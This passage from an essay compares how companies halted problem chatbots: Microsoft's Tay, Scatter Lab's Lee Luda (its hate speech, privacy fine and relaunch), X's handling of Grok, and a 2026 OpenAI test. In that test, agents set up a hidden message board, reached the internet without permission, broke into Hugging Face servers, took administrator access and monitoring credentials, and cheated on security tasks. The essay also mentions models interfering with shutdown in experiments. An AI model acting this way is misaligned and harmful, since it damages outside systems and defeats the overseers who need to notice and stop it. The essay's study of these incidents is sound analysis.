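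Withdrawing a product is easiest before anyone uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from the model but did not have to take anything away from its customers.

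### The owner wanted it stopped

Microsoft had no reason to keep Tay online once the bot was insulting people in the company's name. Scatter Lab was in much the same position in January 2021 with Lee Luda (or Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student.

Luda started on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Like XiaoIce, it was partly a retrieval system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it selected its replies from 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. It soon made hostile remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. It also emerged that Scatter Lab had taken the messages from users of its other apps, who had not knowingly agreed to this.

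Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reported that on 11 January 2021 the company behind Luda apologised and said it would suspend the bot and return after improving it. It suspended Luda the next day, 20 days after the launch. By then the bot was far more popular than Tay had been on its first day. Pulse News' *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) reported 400,000 users, while The Star's *S. Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021) reported more than 750,000. The company later gave a figure of 820,000.

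After suspending the service, Scatter Lab decided on 15 January to destroy Luda's database and conversation model once the authorities had finished investigating them, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. This would have left no program to reactivate by accident, as happened with Tay.

Scatter Lab would have been under pressure to suspend Luda even if it had wanted to keep the bot running. South Korea's privacy regulator opened its investigation on the day of the suspension, and in April it ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $90,000, for eight violations of the law.

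Some users wanted to keep Luda. In Kim Jung-min and Sarah Chea's interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (2021), Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, described letters from people who missed the bot. One person wrote that Luda had congratulated them on their birthday when even their parents had not, and asked what they should do without her. The chief executive had an obvious reason to tell such stories while he was preparing a new version, but they suggest that Scatter Lab had more to consider than Microsoft did.

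He also described a mistake much like Microsoft's. Before the launch, Scatter Lab had tested Luda on about 2,000 people for six months and based its list of forbidden words on their conversations. The public was about 410 times as large as the test group and found many other ways to provoke the bot.

Luda came back on 27 October 2022, 21 months after the suspension. The new version wrote its own sentences instead of reusing people's messages, and Scatter Lab had added software to detect and penalise abusive users. Seungjin Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56 percent of a random sample of replies had been safe, above the company's target of 99 percent. At that rate, a bot that posted as much as Tay did on its first day would have produced about 420 unsafe tweets. A random sample of ordinary conversations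 is also weak evidence of how a bot would react to a crowd of trolls.

Scatter Lab brought back the same character after repairs, which Microsoft had promised to do with Tay but never managed. An owner may want to stop a bot immediately and still hope to relaunch it.

X reacted differently in 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. After nearly a week of protests, the company's safety team blamed the users and threatened to suspend their accounts, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. It said that it removed illegal content, but it did not apologise for what Grok could do or announce any change to the bot. Microsoft also blamed users in March 2016, but it had already taken Tay offline.

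Owners must also understand what a system is doing before they can want to stop it. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in one of its tests. The staff on call found that agents were communicating through an improvised message board and decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July, 22 days after the alert. It later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

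There is no sign that the staff on call approved of what the agents went on to do. They could have stopped the test but did not recognise how serious the situation was. Staff are much less likely to make that mistake when a chatbot tweets praise of Hitler, as Tay did.

### Tay could only post text

When Microsoft stopped Tay, the bot left behind tweets and screenshots but nothing that could act on its own. OpenAI's agents could run programs and use other computers, and their access grew while the tests continued. OpenAI's report gives these dates for 2026:

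- On 26 May, an agent reached the internet although it was not supposed to have access.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a service on OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by 8 July, but the same day the agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- From 10 to 12 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that they were able to run their own code on 41 of its servers.
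- On 19 July, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. A security alert that day led the company to begin stopping the tests.

OpenAI's repairs in early July failed to contain the agents because they looked for new ways around the controls when the company restarted the tests. Stopping the agents themselves was more effective, and OpenAI could do this because it still controlled the model mainly responsible for the attack, an unreleased prototype. The company later said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype, even from its own researchers (Fortune, 2026).

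Microsoft had only tweets to clean up after it shut Tay down. Stopping an agent does not necessarily undo its work, so someone also has to find and remove anything it left behind. According to Axios, a second OpenAI model, in a separate test on 19 July, found key material left by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access.

OpenAI's agents also had a stronger tendency to keep going than Tay. The company says they were mainly trying to cheat on difficult security tests and rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. It does not name avoiding being switched off as a cause, so the incident does not confirm the argument that planning systems will protect themselves. However, the agents did treat restrictions as obstacles to their task, and they could treat a shutdown the same way. In laboratory experiments, some recent language models have interfered with a shutdown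 mechanism to finish a task, although the results depend heavily on the models' instructions.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Axios does not report that they used these to interfere with the monitoring, but an agent that did so could delay the alert that would prompt its owner to stop it.
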